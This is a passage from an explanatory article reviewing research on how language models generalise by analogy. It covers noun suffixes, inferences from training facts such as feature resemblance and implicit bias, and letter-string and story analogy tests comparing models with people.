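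Hofmann and colleagues tested this on 48,995 real adjectives from the Pile, with ten different endings. GPT-J chose the more frequent noun for 89.5 per cent of them. The figure was 84.2 per cent for adjectives in -ive, even though that ending is a poor guide to the noun's suffix. The model therefore seems to have stored information about many individual nouns.

They then looked at adjectives for which only one of the two nouns occurs in the corpus. They measured GPT-J's confidence by subtracting the log-probability of the missing noun from that of the existing one. GPT-J was more confident about nouns that occur more than 100 times than about nouns that occur at most ten times. This was true for all 12 prompts and all ten endings, including the most regular ones.

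The size of the effect depended on how much the two suffixes compete. For adjectives in -ish, whose neighbours all take -ness, frequency added little because confidence was already high. It added much more for adjectives in -ive and -ous, whose neighbours are split between the two suffixes. The degree of competition accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the effect (r² = 0.75).

As with birthplaces, high confidence can come from memory or from a pattern. GPT-J may be confident about a frequent noun ending in -iveness because the noun occurred often in its training data, and about a rare noun ending in -ishness because all similar words follow the same pattern.

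Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J handles none of the ten endings by rule. The frequency test supports a weaker conclusion, because its words appeared in GPT-J's training data. The test counts against theories in which regular words are not stored, but a model could store words and still apply rules to new ones. A program that combined stored words with graded rules like those of Albright and Hayes would also be less confident where suffixes compete, and having stored the word would help it more in those cases. The evidence about new words comes from the nonce adjectives, where analogy has a smaller advantage.

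### Human speakers count words differently

The researchers also asked 22 native English speakers to choose a noun for each of the made-up adjectives, and gave the same choices to GPT-4, a larger and more recent model. The table shows how often each program or language model agreed with most speakers on the two variable endings.

| Compared with the speakers' majority choice | -ive | -ous |
|---|---|---|
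| Rules, types | 72.0% | 56.0% |
| Analogy, types | 76.0% | 64.0% |
| Analogy, tokens | 70.0% | 52.0% |
| GPT-J | 63.2% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 | 44.0% | 40.0% |

The type-based exemplar model was the worst match for GPT-J but is the best match for people. This fits earlier evidence that speakers generalise over the different words they know and give little weight to how often each one occurs. Speakers count "manipulativeness" as one example of -ness, however many times they have read it, while GPT-J and GPT-4 seem to treat each occurrence as further evidence.

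A second comparison used 2,835 rare English words. People rate a rare word such as "precancellation" as familiar because they recognise its parts, and on average they rated the words with recognisable parts as more familiar than those without. GPT-J gave the words with recognisable parts slightly lower probabilities than the others, and its probabilities followed word frequency much more closely than people's ratings did.

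The human choices are a weak standard for -ive and -ous, however, because speakers barely agreed with one another. Each adjective received 11 answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the preprint reports agreement of 0.90 for -ish but only 0.10 for -ive and 0.05 for -ous. For many words, the "human" answer was therefore a narrow majority. Most or all of the speakers also had a university education, whereas much of the Pile is informal web text. The researchers could not get probabilities from GPT-4, so they asked it directly which noun it preferred, and its scores are not strictly comparable with GPT-J's.

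Researchers also dispute whether people form words by analogy. Albright and Hayes found that an analogical model of English past tenses missed patterns that depend on abstract structure, and favoured implausible forms because of a single very similar verb. They took this as evidence that people use rules. GPT-J's answer for "pepulative" looks rather like the behaviour they thought implausible in people.

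Later experiments found a role for both rules and analogy. Rácz, Beckner and colleagues report in *Rules, Analogy, and Social Factors codetermine past-tense formation patterns in English* that the exemplar model predicted people's choices for invented verbs better than the rule learner did, but that the rules explained some further variation. In a 2020 experiment, Rácz and colleagues had people play a word game with an automated partner that used its own mix of regular and irregular past tenses. Rules and analogy both helped predict people's choices before the game. After the game, people's choices shifted towards the partner's, and the exemplar model accounted for the shift much better than the rule learner did.

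### Beyond one model and two suffixes

The title of the University of Oxford's announcement of the study, *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and 'memories'*, is much broader than the experiment supports. The main evidence concerns GPT-J, a 2021 model, and two English suffixes. The comparison with GPT-4 is weaker because its training data are not public, so the researchers had to use programs trained on the Pile. In the preprint, the token-based exemplar model again matched GPT-4 best on the variable endings, with 80 per cent for -ous but only 50 per cent for -ive, which is no better than guessing.

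The study also compares GPT-J with just one rule learner and one exemplar model. Both use only the form of words, while a language model can also use their meaning. A rule learner given different information might match GPT-J's choices better, but even identical choices would not show that the two compute them in the same way.

Researchers have also used invented words to test models in other languages. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) reports that a language's number of speakers predicts model accuracy better than the complexity of its grammar. Languages with more speakers usually have more text online, so this result is consistent with models generalising from stored examples. But models could also need a lot of text to learn rules, so accuracy alone does not show whether they form words by rule or by analogy.

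In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, Wilson and Frank (2026) tested a different kind of generalisation, from active to passive sentences. They taught people and several language models an invented verb, "blorked", using only active sentences. Four nouns could be its subject and four others its object. They then tested whether learners put the object nouns first and the subject nouns after "by" in passive sentences such as "the ____ has always been blorked by the ____".

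In the first experiment, the new verb's subjects were white things and its objects were red things, a combination that fits no known English verb. Human participants did about as well on passives as on actives, but every model did worse on passives. The same happened when the subjects were buildings and the objects were vehicles, which fits a few uncommon verbs such as "shelter". In the third experiment, the subjects were people and the objects were drinks, as with "sip" or "gulp". Wilson and Frank conclude that the models succeeded only when they could give the new verb a meaning like that of an existing one.

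This result supports the idea that models depend on similar known words, although here the words are similar in meaning rather than spelling. The models were small, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers also had to train them further on active sentences alone, which may itself have made the passive less likely. People learned from the same sentence patterns and still extended the verb to the passive, even when it resembled no verb they knew.

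## How does a fact about one thing become a claim about another?

GPT-J seems to choose a suffix for an invented adjective based on how similar the adjective is to known ones, and a model can extend facts from one thing to similar things in much the same way. Suppose a training text mentions that Mary grew up in France, went to French schools and wrote her books in French, but never gives her native language. A model trained on this text can still answer "French" when asked for it. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026), the source of this example, calls this statistical generalization. The model infers a new fact from facts it has learned, using a rule that the training text rarely states and that is not always true.

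Researchers also call this out-of-context reasoning, because the premises come from the training data and not from the context, which is the text in the prompt. A network that only stored its training sentences would have to guess Mary's native language. Researchers have recently developed theories to explain why networks do better than guessing, and these theories cover baseless claims as well as sound ones.

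### How a bed becomes furniture

Xu and colleagues proved for a very small network that training on some facts can produce others that the training data never contained. Their pika example has false premises, but their test data also include true ones:

- bed, used for, resting
- sofa, used for, resting
- sofa, is a, piece of furniture

The first two triples form the similarity premise. The third, the attribution premise, gives the sofa a further property. The network trains on all three, and the test is whether it then completes "bed, is a" with "piece of furniture".

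At the start, nothing in the network links beds to sofas. It represents each entity by a vector (a list of numbers), and Xu and colleagues assume random vectors at right angles to one another. A bed is therefore as unlike a sofa as it is unlike a hawk. A matrix V, which training adjusts, turns each entity's vector into a new one. The network then scores each possible answer by multiplying the new vector, entry by entry, with a vector w for that answer and adding up the results. Apart from a contribution from the relation "is a", which is the same for both entities, the score for furniture is:

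score(furniture | bed) = w(furniture) · V(bed)

In the first of two training stages, "bed, used for" and "sofa, used for" have the same correct answer, "resting", so each training step moves V(bed) and V(sofa) in the same direction to raise the score for that answer. This shared movement soon outweighs the random differences between the two vectors. Xu and colleagues prove that the cosine between them can be made arbitrarily close to 1 by making the network large enough.

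In the second stage, V stays fixed and training adjusts the answer vectors. To learn that a sofa is furniture, the network has to make w(furniture) · V(sofa) large. Since V(bed) now points in almost the same direction as V(sofa), w(furniture) · V(bed) becomes large too, so the network also answers that a bed is furniture. Xu and colleagues call this mechanism feature resemblance.

They tested it with 100 pairs of made-up entities, each pair with its own shared property and its own category, so guessing would succeed about one time in 100. Both a one-layer network and GPT-2, a 12-layer transformer trained from scratch, completed every test triple correctly. The proof requires the similarity facts to occur more often than the category facts, but this seems unnecessary in practice. With equal frequencies, the one-layer network still made no mistakes, although the cosine reached only 0.67.

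The mechanism has no step that checks whether the shared property is relevant to the inferred one. In another example from the data, ants and bees are both small, and bees are insects. Mice are also small, so if a network learned nothing else about them, the same movement of vectors would make it classify them as insects. A model trained on ordinary text has learned much more about mice, and those facts move their vector elsewhere. This kind of error is more likely for an obscure entity that appears in only one or two sentences, because little else determines what it resembles.

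### Why the order of the facts matters

A network can also learn the three facts about beds and sofas in two phases. If it first learns that both are for resting, and later that sofas are furniture, the category transfers to beds as before. The category does not transfer if the network first learns that beds are for resting and sofas are furniture, and only later that sofas are for resting.

When the network learns the similarity between beds and sofas last, the first phase moves V(bed) towards "resting" and V(sofa) towards "furniture", which are unrelated directions. In the second phase, the network can fit the new fact about sofas by changing the answer vector for "resting", without bringing V(bed) and V(sofa) closer together. It then gets all three training facts right but does no better than chance at predicting the category of beds.

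The proof assumes that V stays fixed throughout the second phase, which makes this failure hard to avoid. Xu and colleagues therefore also trained one-layer networks with no part held fixed, and these failed in the same way, with a success rate of 0.67 per cent.

The table shows how often the category transferred. The first two rows use the made-up entities. For the other rows, the researchers fine-tuned pretrained language models on English sentences about things such as beds, sofas, eagles and hawks.

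| Network or model | All facts together | Likeness first, category later | Likeness completed last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer network | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-2 | 100% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3-1B | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84% | 75% | 34% |

The pretrained models also do worse when the likeness is taught last, but the effect is weaker. Their training data probably already included the fact that beds are furniture, so some of their correct answers may be recall. The cosines also fit the theory less well. In Llama, training on everything together aligned the entities slightly better than teaching the likeness first (0.82 against 0.80), yet the success rate was 13 points lower. In Qwen-3-8B, cosines between full hidden states barely differed between the three conditions. The expected pattern appeared only when the researchers kept just the strongest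 20 per cent of certain activations.

Developers usually shuffle pretraining text, so facts about beds and sofas appear mixed together, as in the first column. Order matters more when a developer later fine-tunes a model on new facts. If the model learns a fact about one thing and only later learns that another thing is like it, it may not apply the earlier fact to the second thing.

### Chains and proportions

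Xu and colleagues show that their small network can use analogy to join two facts, such as that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. It can do this if the training data also contain an "identity bridge", a triple that links Texas to itself. "Dallas" and "Texas" then share the answer "Texas", so their vectors align and the network applies Texas's capital to Dallas. GPT-2 succeeded on 99.7 per cent of such pairs of facts with the bridges and on none without them. Anthropic found evidence that a much larger model joins facts in separate steps, which suggests that commercial systems can do so without relying on this kind of analogy.

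Proportions, such as "horse is to donkey as wolf is to fox", have a geometry of their own. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) traces it in a synthetic task, where models first learn the training facts, then learn to chain them, and only later learn to complete analogies. Before the last step, the vectors of entities in different categories come into alignment. The model can then turn a source entity e(s) into its counterpart e(t) by adding roughly the same vector f each time:

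e(t) ≈ e(s) + f

If the vector from "horse" to "donkey" also leads from "wolf" to "fox", a model can complete the analogy by adding that vector to "wolf". This ability was more fragile than chaining. It depended heavily on the data and on training settings such as weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, and larger models were not always better at it. The same study found signs of similar geometry in pretrained language models.

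### Raul speaks French and codes in Java

Huang, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) that the same mechanism can produce both useful inferences and invented facts. In their example, a model is fine-tuned on three statements: a person lives in a certain place, that person speaks French, and Raul lives in the same place. The model infers that Raul speaks French. If the second statement is instead that the person codes in Java, the model infers that Raul codes in Java.

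For the full experiment, the researchers divided a list of invented names into five groups. Everyone in a group shared one fact, such as living in Paris, and one implication, such as speaking French. The training data gave the fact for everyone but the implication for only 20 per cent of them. The researchers then tested whether a model would extend the implication to the other 80 per cent.

One of the five sets of pairings matched cities with their actual languages. The researchers made up the other four, which matched cities with the wrong languages (Paris might be paired with Japanese), countries with programming languages, professions with colours, and sports with music.

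They scored each model by the average rank of the implied answer among ten candidates, the five facts and the five implications. A rank of 0 means that the model gave the implied answer the highest probability. Ordering all ten at random would give an average of 4.5, but a model that had learned only to answer a question about languages with some language would average 2, so 2 is the fairer baseline for chance.

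| Model | City and real language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

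All five models extended the real pairing almost perfectly. Of the 20 averages for arbitrary pairings, 17 are below 2 and ten are below 1, so the models usually extended those too, though less reliably. Some results are weak. OLMo's 1.84 for professions and colours is barely better than picking a colour at random, and Qwen's 4.55 for wrong languages has a standard error of 2.33 over three runs.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the real pairing was easier because it agreed with what the models had learned in pretraining. That agreement also makes the real pairing less informative about fine-tuning, since a model that already associates Paris with French needs only to learn that Raul lives in Paris. Models have no such association between an invented person's sport and the kind of music they like, so the arbitrary pairings better test whether models carry over a pattern from a few examples.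 Four people per group with both the fact and the implication were enough for them to do so.

The training data support the conclusion about Java as well as the one about French, because everyone in Paris, where Raul lives, whose programming language appears in the data codes in Java. The inference about French is better because people who live in a place need its language to talk to one another, but the training sentences do not contain that reason. Even the inference about French can fail, for example if Raul moved to Paris last week.

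### Why training fills the gap

Many settings of a network's weights can fit the same training sentences and still disagree about everything else. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step, favours some of these settings over others, and this tendency is its implicit bias. Huang and colleagues trace the inference about Raul to it. A small table illustrates the idea, though it is far simpler than their theorem:

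| | Lives in Paris | Speaks French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

The training data fix three of the entries but not x. Suppose training sets x to the value that makes the table smallest. That value depends on how we measure the table's size.

One measure is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Here it is √(3 + x²), which is smallest when x is 0, so a procedure that minimised it would leave Raul's French blank.

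Another measure is the nuclear norm. Any table of numbers is a sum of simple patterns, each consisting of one row repeated at different strengths, and the nuclear norm adds up the sizes of these patterns when one chooses them at right angles to one another. For a two-by-two table, it equals the square root of the sum of squares plus twice the absolute value of the determinant. The determinant here is 1 × x − 1 × 1, or x − 1, which gives:

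nuclear norm = √(3 + x² + 2|x − 1|)

For x up to 1, this simplifies to √(4 + (1 − x)²), and above 1 it is 1 + x, so it is smallest when x is 1.

| Value of x | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.732 | 2.236 |
| 0.5 | 1.803 | 2.062 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.291 | 2.5 |

When x is 1, the two rows are identical, and a single pattern, "lives in Paris and speaks French", produces both. Any other value needs a second pattern to tell Raul apart from Alice and gives a larger nuclear norm, so minimizing the norm fills the gap with 1. The calculation is the same if the second column is "codes in Java", so it would also infer that Raul codes in Java because Alice does.

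The theorem concerns a network with one attention layer, the part of a transformer that gathers information from the tokens in the prompt. Two matrices, called value and output, turn that information into scores for the possible answers. Transformers normally keep them separate. Huang and colleagues show that training them separately leads towards the smallest nuclear norm for their product, among all solutions that score the right answer above the wrong ones by a fixed margin on the training facts. Theorists often multiply the two matrices beforehand and train the product as one matrix. That version can represent exactly the same answers, but training leads it towards the smallest Frobenius norm.

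To compare the version with separate matrices to the version with a single matrix, the researchers used 80 made-up subjects in 20 groups of four and gave the implication for one subject per group. Both versions learned all the training facts, but only the one with separate matrices predicted the missing implications.

The proof also gives a lower bound on how strongly the network will prefer the implied answer. If each group has m(train) people with both fact and implication, and m(test) people with only the fact, then under some technical conditions:

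margin on the missing implications ≥ the smaller of √(m(train) / m(test)) and 1

With the 20 and 80 per cent of the larger experiment, the bound is √(20/80), or half, of the margin that the training facts must have. It stays above zero even if only one person in each group has both the fact and the implication. The bound does not depend on whether the two are causally connected, so in this network a coincidence transfers as strongly as a real regularity.

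### Working out that an unnamed city is Paris

A model can also infer a fact from scattered evidence about the thing itself. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between well-known cities and a place labelled only "City 50337". When asked what City 50337 was, the model could answer "Paris", although no training document had named it.

The experiment used five hidden cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos), with about 5,000 training examples for each. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model could not rely on close neighbours, and the researchers added noise to the distances so they would not exactly match figures from pretraining. Across ten fine-tuned models, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56 per cent of the time. In multiple-choice questions about typical food, where the wrong options came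 from neighbouring countries, it gave the right dish an average probability of 57 per cent. This required combining the hidden location with what it had learned about food in pretraining.

The conclusion about Raul is based on facts about other people, whereas each distance is evidence about City 50337 itself. Three exact distances usually determine a location on a globe. The model still infers the city's location, but not by analogy, and enough good measurements would determine the answer.

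The researchers also put up to 200 of the training documents into the prompt and had the model answer without first reasoning in writing. GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities this way. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models probably worked out the hidden information during training rather than when asked. If so, a model may already have learned that "City 50337 is Paris" before a user asks, much as if it had read the fact. Recalled and inferred answers would then be hard to tell apart by how the model produces them. To signal the inference, the model would also need to name the distances as its evidence, and being able to name Paris does not mean it can do that.

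The ability was uneven across their other tasks. After training on inputs and outputs of unnamed functions, GPT-3.5 could often write a correct definition of simple ones, such as x + 14, but struggled when a function combined multiplication with addition. Another task mixed two functions without labelling either, and the model identified them poorly, though better than chance. In a third, the training data contained only individual coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time from one that lands heads 80 per cent of the time with 90 per cent confidence. The models often chose the wrong bias when asked directly, but those trained on the 80 per cent coin gave that value a higher probability, which was enough to sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models correctly. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both.

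### From small networks to full-scale pretraining

The proofs describe networks much simpler than a commercial model. Xu and colleagues use prompts of two tokens, an entity and a relation, and train one part of the network at a time. Huang and colleagues let the network learn its attention weights only in the single-matrix version, which fails to generalise. In the version that does generalise, they fix those weights in advance and leave the full analysis for later work. These results show that gradient descent can turn shared properties into new claims, but not how often it does so in a model trained on trillions of tokens.

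Fine-tuning experiments use real language models, but they concentrate the evidence. Treutlein and colleagues trained their models on thousands of documents about one narrow subject. They point out that evidence in pretraining text would be more varied and scattered among many irrelevant documents. They expect this could make the inference harder, though the greater variety might also help. Fine-tuning on a small set of examples can also have effects well beyond their subject. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which a model trained to give nineteenth-century bird names began to act in general as if it belonged to that century. The same sentences might therefore have a different effect if they were spread through a large corpus.

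*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* comes closer to pretraining because it tests which of the facts a model already has will support new inferences. The researchers fine-tuned eleven open models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on new associations for familiar things. For instance, they tested whether a model that learns to answer "crab" for Paris will also answer "crab" for Munich. The study covered 70 relations.

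Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how well a linear function (a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state) could read out the relevant fact. This measure was a better predictor of whether the new association would spread than the model's ability to recall the fact. It still helped to predict the spread after the researchers controlled for recall, the size of the relation and how often the subjects occurred. They call a fact "active" if it supports such inferences, and "inert" if the model can recall it but does not build on it. This fits the idea behind feature resemblance, that what transfers depends on how a model arranges its representations. A correct answer to a factual question is therefore a poor guide to whether the model will extrapolate from that fact.

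Transfer can also depend on the order in which a training sentence states a fact, which a person might not expect. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) estimates how much a training sentence would change a model's probability of giving a certain answer. One test used the invented fact that Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia. A training sentence that gave his name before his office had some influence on a prompt that gave the office and required the name. But this influence stayed the same after the researchers deleted the office from the sentence, so it came from the name alone. Treutlein and colleagues did find transfer in the reverse direction for simple arithmetic functions. They suggest that their models could draw on what they had learned about inverting functions in pretraining, which would not help with an arbitrary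 fact about a president.

Tests on frontier models suggest that a model can follow a familiar association even when it has the facts to correct it. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of someone who wants to visit a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which suits most short trips but would leave the car at home. The researchers had a GPT model generate everyday questions with similar traps, then filtered and varied them to produce a set of 500. The models they tested, from four developers, got between 3.6 and 36.4 per cent wrong.

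Another 2,925 questions each described a scientist in terms that fitted two similar people, then added a fact that ruled one out. Error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 per cent across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. Models made many of these errors despite correctly answering separate questions about the deciding facts, so missing knowledge cannot explain them all.

Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to frequency in pretraining. In their theory, if the misleading association is nine times as common as the correct one, the wrong answer becomes at least roughly nine times as probable as the correct one. This result depends on assuming that the prompt's wording does not shift the balance between the two candidates, which makes frequency decisive from the start. The assumption is least plausible when both candidates often appeared together in the training text and the model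 learned to distinguish them, and they accept that the model may then avoid the error. Outsiders cannot check the frequencies because the tested models' training text is unpublished.

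## How well does analogy serve models on unfamiliar tasks?

Inferring a birthplace from a name only extends a single fact, whereas an unfamiliar task requires a model to work out a procedure from an example and apply it to new material. Much of the debate over whether language models can do this concerns letter-string puzzles, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed as a simple setting for studying analogy in people. For example, if a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m, because they notice that the last letter was replaced by the next one in the alphabet and do the same with l.

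The answer i j k e also follows a rule, "replace the last letter with e". Researchers mark it wrong because that rule is less abstract, so a score on these puzzles partly reflects their judgement of which rule is best.

### GPT-3 against students

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave letter-string puzzles to 57 students and to GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. The puzzles used six transformations, such as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, removing a repeated letter and sorting a scrambled string. In harder puzzles, the string to be transformed also took a different form from the example. It might double every letter (i i j j k k l l), run backwards or consist of numbers. The researchers called each difference a generalization, and a puzzle could have up to three.

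GPT-3 got more answers right than the students, with an odds ratio of 1.76. The odds of a right answer are its probability divided by the probability of a wrong one. If the students had been right half the time, GPT-3 would have been right about 64 per cent of the time. Most of GPT-3's advantage came from puzzles without generalizations. Each added generalization cut GPT-3's odds by about half and the students' by about a third, and both tended to do worse on the same kinds of puzzle.

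The researchers also wrote a new set of puzzles, the Digit Matrices, in which the solver fills the last cell of a three-by-three grid of digits. GPT-3 did better than the average of 40 students, though the best student solved every puzzle. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 could solve new problems by analogy without any training on them. The matrices were new, but the letter strings used the ordinary alphabet, which must have appeared many times in GPT-3's training text.

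### The same puzzles in a shuffled alphabet

Hodel and West's *Response* (2023) therefore tested GPT-3 on letter strings from an invented alphabet. One such alphabet, which both sides of the dispute have used, begins:

x y l k w b f z t n j r q a h …

One analogy puzzle uses a reordered alphabet in which k is the fourth letter, w the fifth, a the fourteenth and h the fifteenth. If x y l k becomes x y l w, then j r q a becomes j r q h, because the first three letters stay the same and the last moves forward one place. A solver who mistakenly used the ordinary alphabet might answer j r q b, because b normally follows a.

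The puzzle with a shuffled alphabet uses the same relation as the ordinary one, so a solver with a general idea of "successor" should do about as well on both. A solver that depends on strings like those in its training text should do worse with the shuffled alphabet. Researchers call such altered tests counterfactual tasks.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran the largest test of this kind. They made 28 alphabets by reordering 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and others from non-letter symbols. They recruited 263 people online, who solved 14 puzzles each, and tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with prompts that always included the alphabet. On the simplest puzzles, people stayed accurate in the new alphabets, but the models' accuracy fell sharply. This contrast weakened as the researchers added generalizations to the puzzles,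 because people and models then did poorly even in the ordinary alphabet. They had found the same gap in an earlier study with 136 people, which *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) summarises.

Lewis and Mitchell tested whether the models understood the invented alphabets by giving them a letter and asking which one came next, or which came before. The models were generally accurate, which suggests that misunderstanding the alphabets does not explain their errors on the analogies.

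The researchers also altered the Digit Matrices. When they moved the empty cell away from the bottom right corner, the models' accuracy again fell sharply while people's did not. When they replaced the digits with symbols, accuracy changed little for either group. The models therefore handled unfamiliar symbols better than an unfamiliar position for the empty cell.

### Analogy or counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, accept that GPT-4 does badly with a shuffled alphabet, where it solved only 21.7 per cent of their puzzles. They attribute this to the counting involved, which language models are known to do badly. To see that k and w are one step apart, a solver has to find their positions in the shuffled list.

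Researchers gave letter-string puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that can write and run code. Without being told to, it used code to replace each letter with its position in the puzzle's alphabet. In one puzzle, the first pair of strings became 1 2 3 4 and 1 2 3 5, and j r q a became 11 12 13 14. The answer was therefore 11 12 13 15, which converts back to j r q h. With code, GPT-4's accuracy did not differ detectably from that of about 200 people, half of whom solved puzzles with steps of one place and half with steps of two. When told not to run code, the same version solved 22.5 per cent of the puzzles. Having GPT-4 reason in writing before answering helped somewhat, but its accuracy remained well below people's.

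Webb and colleagues also asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters of the shuffled alphabet were, for distances from two places back to two places forward. It was right 10.8 per cent of the time, worse than picking a number from that range at random. This is compatible with the good scores on Lewis and Mitchell's check, because a model only has to copy the letter printed to the right of k to name the letter after it, but has to compare two positions to find that w is one step from k. A letter-string puzzle requires both operations.

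In their reply, the researchers concede that GPT-4 could not reliably count positions on its own, and that people can do so without writing code. They also concede that the code turned an unfamiliar puzzle into a sequence of numbers, a kind of problem common in GPT-4's training text. They answer that people often solve a problem by redescribing it as one they know. They limit their conclusion to analogy, and leave open that models may depend on retrieving similar examples in other kinds of reasoning.

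The experiment shows that GPT-4 could find and apply the rule when a tool did the counting. Without the tool, it still got nearly four in five puzzles wrong, and knowing that the model miscounted doesn't help someone who receives j r q b. In 38 per cent of its errors, GPT-4 had followed a valid but less abstract rule, about the same share as among people's errors in earlier work. One such rule here would be to replace the last letter with w. Miscounting also seems a poor explanation for the results on the matrices with a moved gap, since they involve no invented alphabet.

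Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, avoided invented alphabets by pairing words with symbols. In one puzzle, "horse", "cat" and "dog" each go with four asterisks, "ant" and "bee" with six exclamation marks, and "chicken" with two. The solver has to supply the symbols for "human". The number of symbols matches the number of legs, and asterisks mark mammals, so the answer is two asterisks. The best model matched people on all puzzles of this type. In another set, where pairs such as "square" and "rectangle" went with upper- and lower-case letters, reordering the examples or including an irrelevant one hurt models' performance more than people's.

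### Finding a relation and applying it

A wrong answer to an analogy does not show whether the model missed the relation or found it but failed to apply it to the new case. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) examines each letter of the answer separately, using the ordinary alphabet and two open models. With two worked examples in the prompt, both models largely solved puzzles in which the last letter moves forward, as when a b c becomes a b d. They found it harder to move the first letter back, as when b c d becomes a c d. On these puzzles, Gemma, one of the two models, learned only part of the pattern. It always kept the last letter unchanged, as it should, but got the new first letter right only 23.6 per cent of the time. The alphabet appears in text forwards much more often than backwards, which may explain why the models did worse when a letter had to move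 back.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, examined the internals of three open models as they completed analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They kept only cases in which the model could name both authors when asked directly, and dropped those in which it answered "George Orwell" without being given Jane Austen's name. The remaining errors were therefore failures of analogy rather than of factual recall.

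The researchers copied a hidden state into a second prompt that leads the model to describe in words what the state contains. Descriptions from the middle and upper layers mentioned facts about Jane Austen and *1984* roughly as often when the model had answered incorrectly as when it had answered correctly. The relation "author of" appeared much less often when the answer was wrong.

They then tried to repair wrong answers by replacing the opening pair with one from a proportion the model had completed correctly, such as another book and its author. If the answer was still wrong, they copied the hidden state of the second item ("Jane Austen" in the example) into the position of the word "as", which links the two halves of the sentence.

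| Model | Errors corrected in total | Errors corrected by a new first pair | Remaining errors corrected by copying the hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 49.8% | 32.3% | 25.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 61.9% | 38.4% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.3% | 35.6% | 30.5% |

With the new pair, Gemma still made 61.6 per cent of its original errors. Copying the hidden state corrected 38.1 per cent of those, or 23.5 per cent of the original total. Lee and colleagues infer that the models had often extracted the relation but not transferred it to the new case. They contrast this with people, who usually find it easy to apply a relation once they have found it.

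The copying figures are probably somewhat high, because the researchers tried every combination of layers and reported the best one. Both repairs also covered only three relations (official languages, authors and composers). Even so, a model can evidently store the fact that Orwell wrote *1984*, be given an example of a book and its author, and still output the wrong name.

In the same study, instruction-tuned models chose which of two stories was analogous to a third, where the wrong option shared more nouns with the third story. The researchers compared the models' hidden states for the words in each pair of stories and counted mutual best matches, in which each word is the other's closest counterpart. When a model chose correctly, the analogous stories had more of these matches, such as "water" with "air" and "house" with "lungs". When it chose wrongly, the story with similar nouns often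 had more. This resembles the aligned features that make a bed inherit the category of a sofa, and here too the alignment could be based on a misleading similarity.

In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's hidden states can reveal an analogy that its answers miss. They trained probes, small classifiers that take hidden states as input, to find parallel phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons, such as (in English) "strength might be weakened, health might be wounded". For each phrase, the probe ranked other phrases from the same sermon. The researchers also prompted language models to rate the candidates, and scored both rankings by mean average precision, which is 1 when every true parallel ranks above all the other candidates.

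A probe on the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 scored 0.93, while the same model scored only 0.18 when prompted. Much of this gap may come from how close the phrases stood in the sermon, rather than from an analogy that the model had encoded but could not express. A ranking based only on that closeness scored 0.98, and the probe could have picked it up from the hidden states. The prompted model saw its candidates in random order, so it had no such cue.

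On a second task, matching stories that illustrate the same proverb, the small model scored about 0.35 with both the probe and prompting, so the probe gave no sign of knowledge that prompting missed. Two much larger models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 0.82 on the stories and at least 0.90 on the sermons when prompted. Only the Llama models, therefore, failed to express the parallels, and these results do not show whether large models have analogies of this kind that they do not report.

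### Fluent reasoning with a wrong answer

Most current systems write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice called chain-of-thought reasoning. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that these steps imitate those in the training data and become unreliable when the problem differs from that data. If so, handling a new problem one familiar step at a time helps less with unfamiliar tasks than one might expect.

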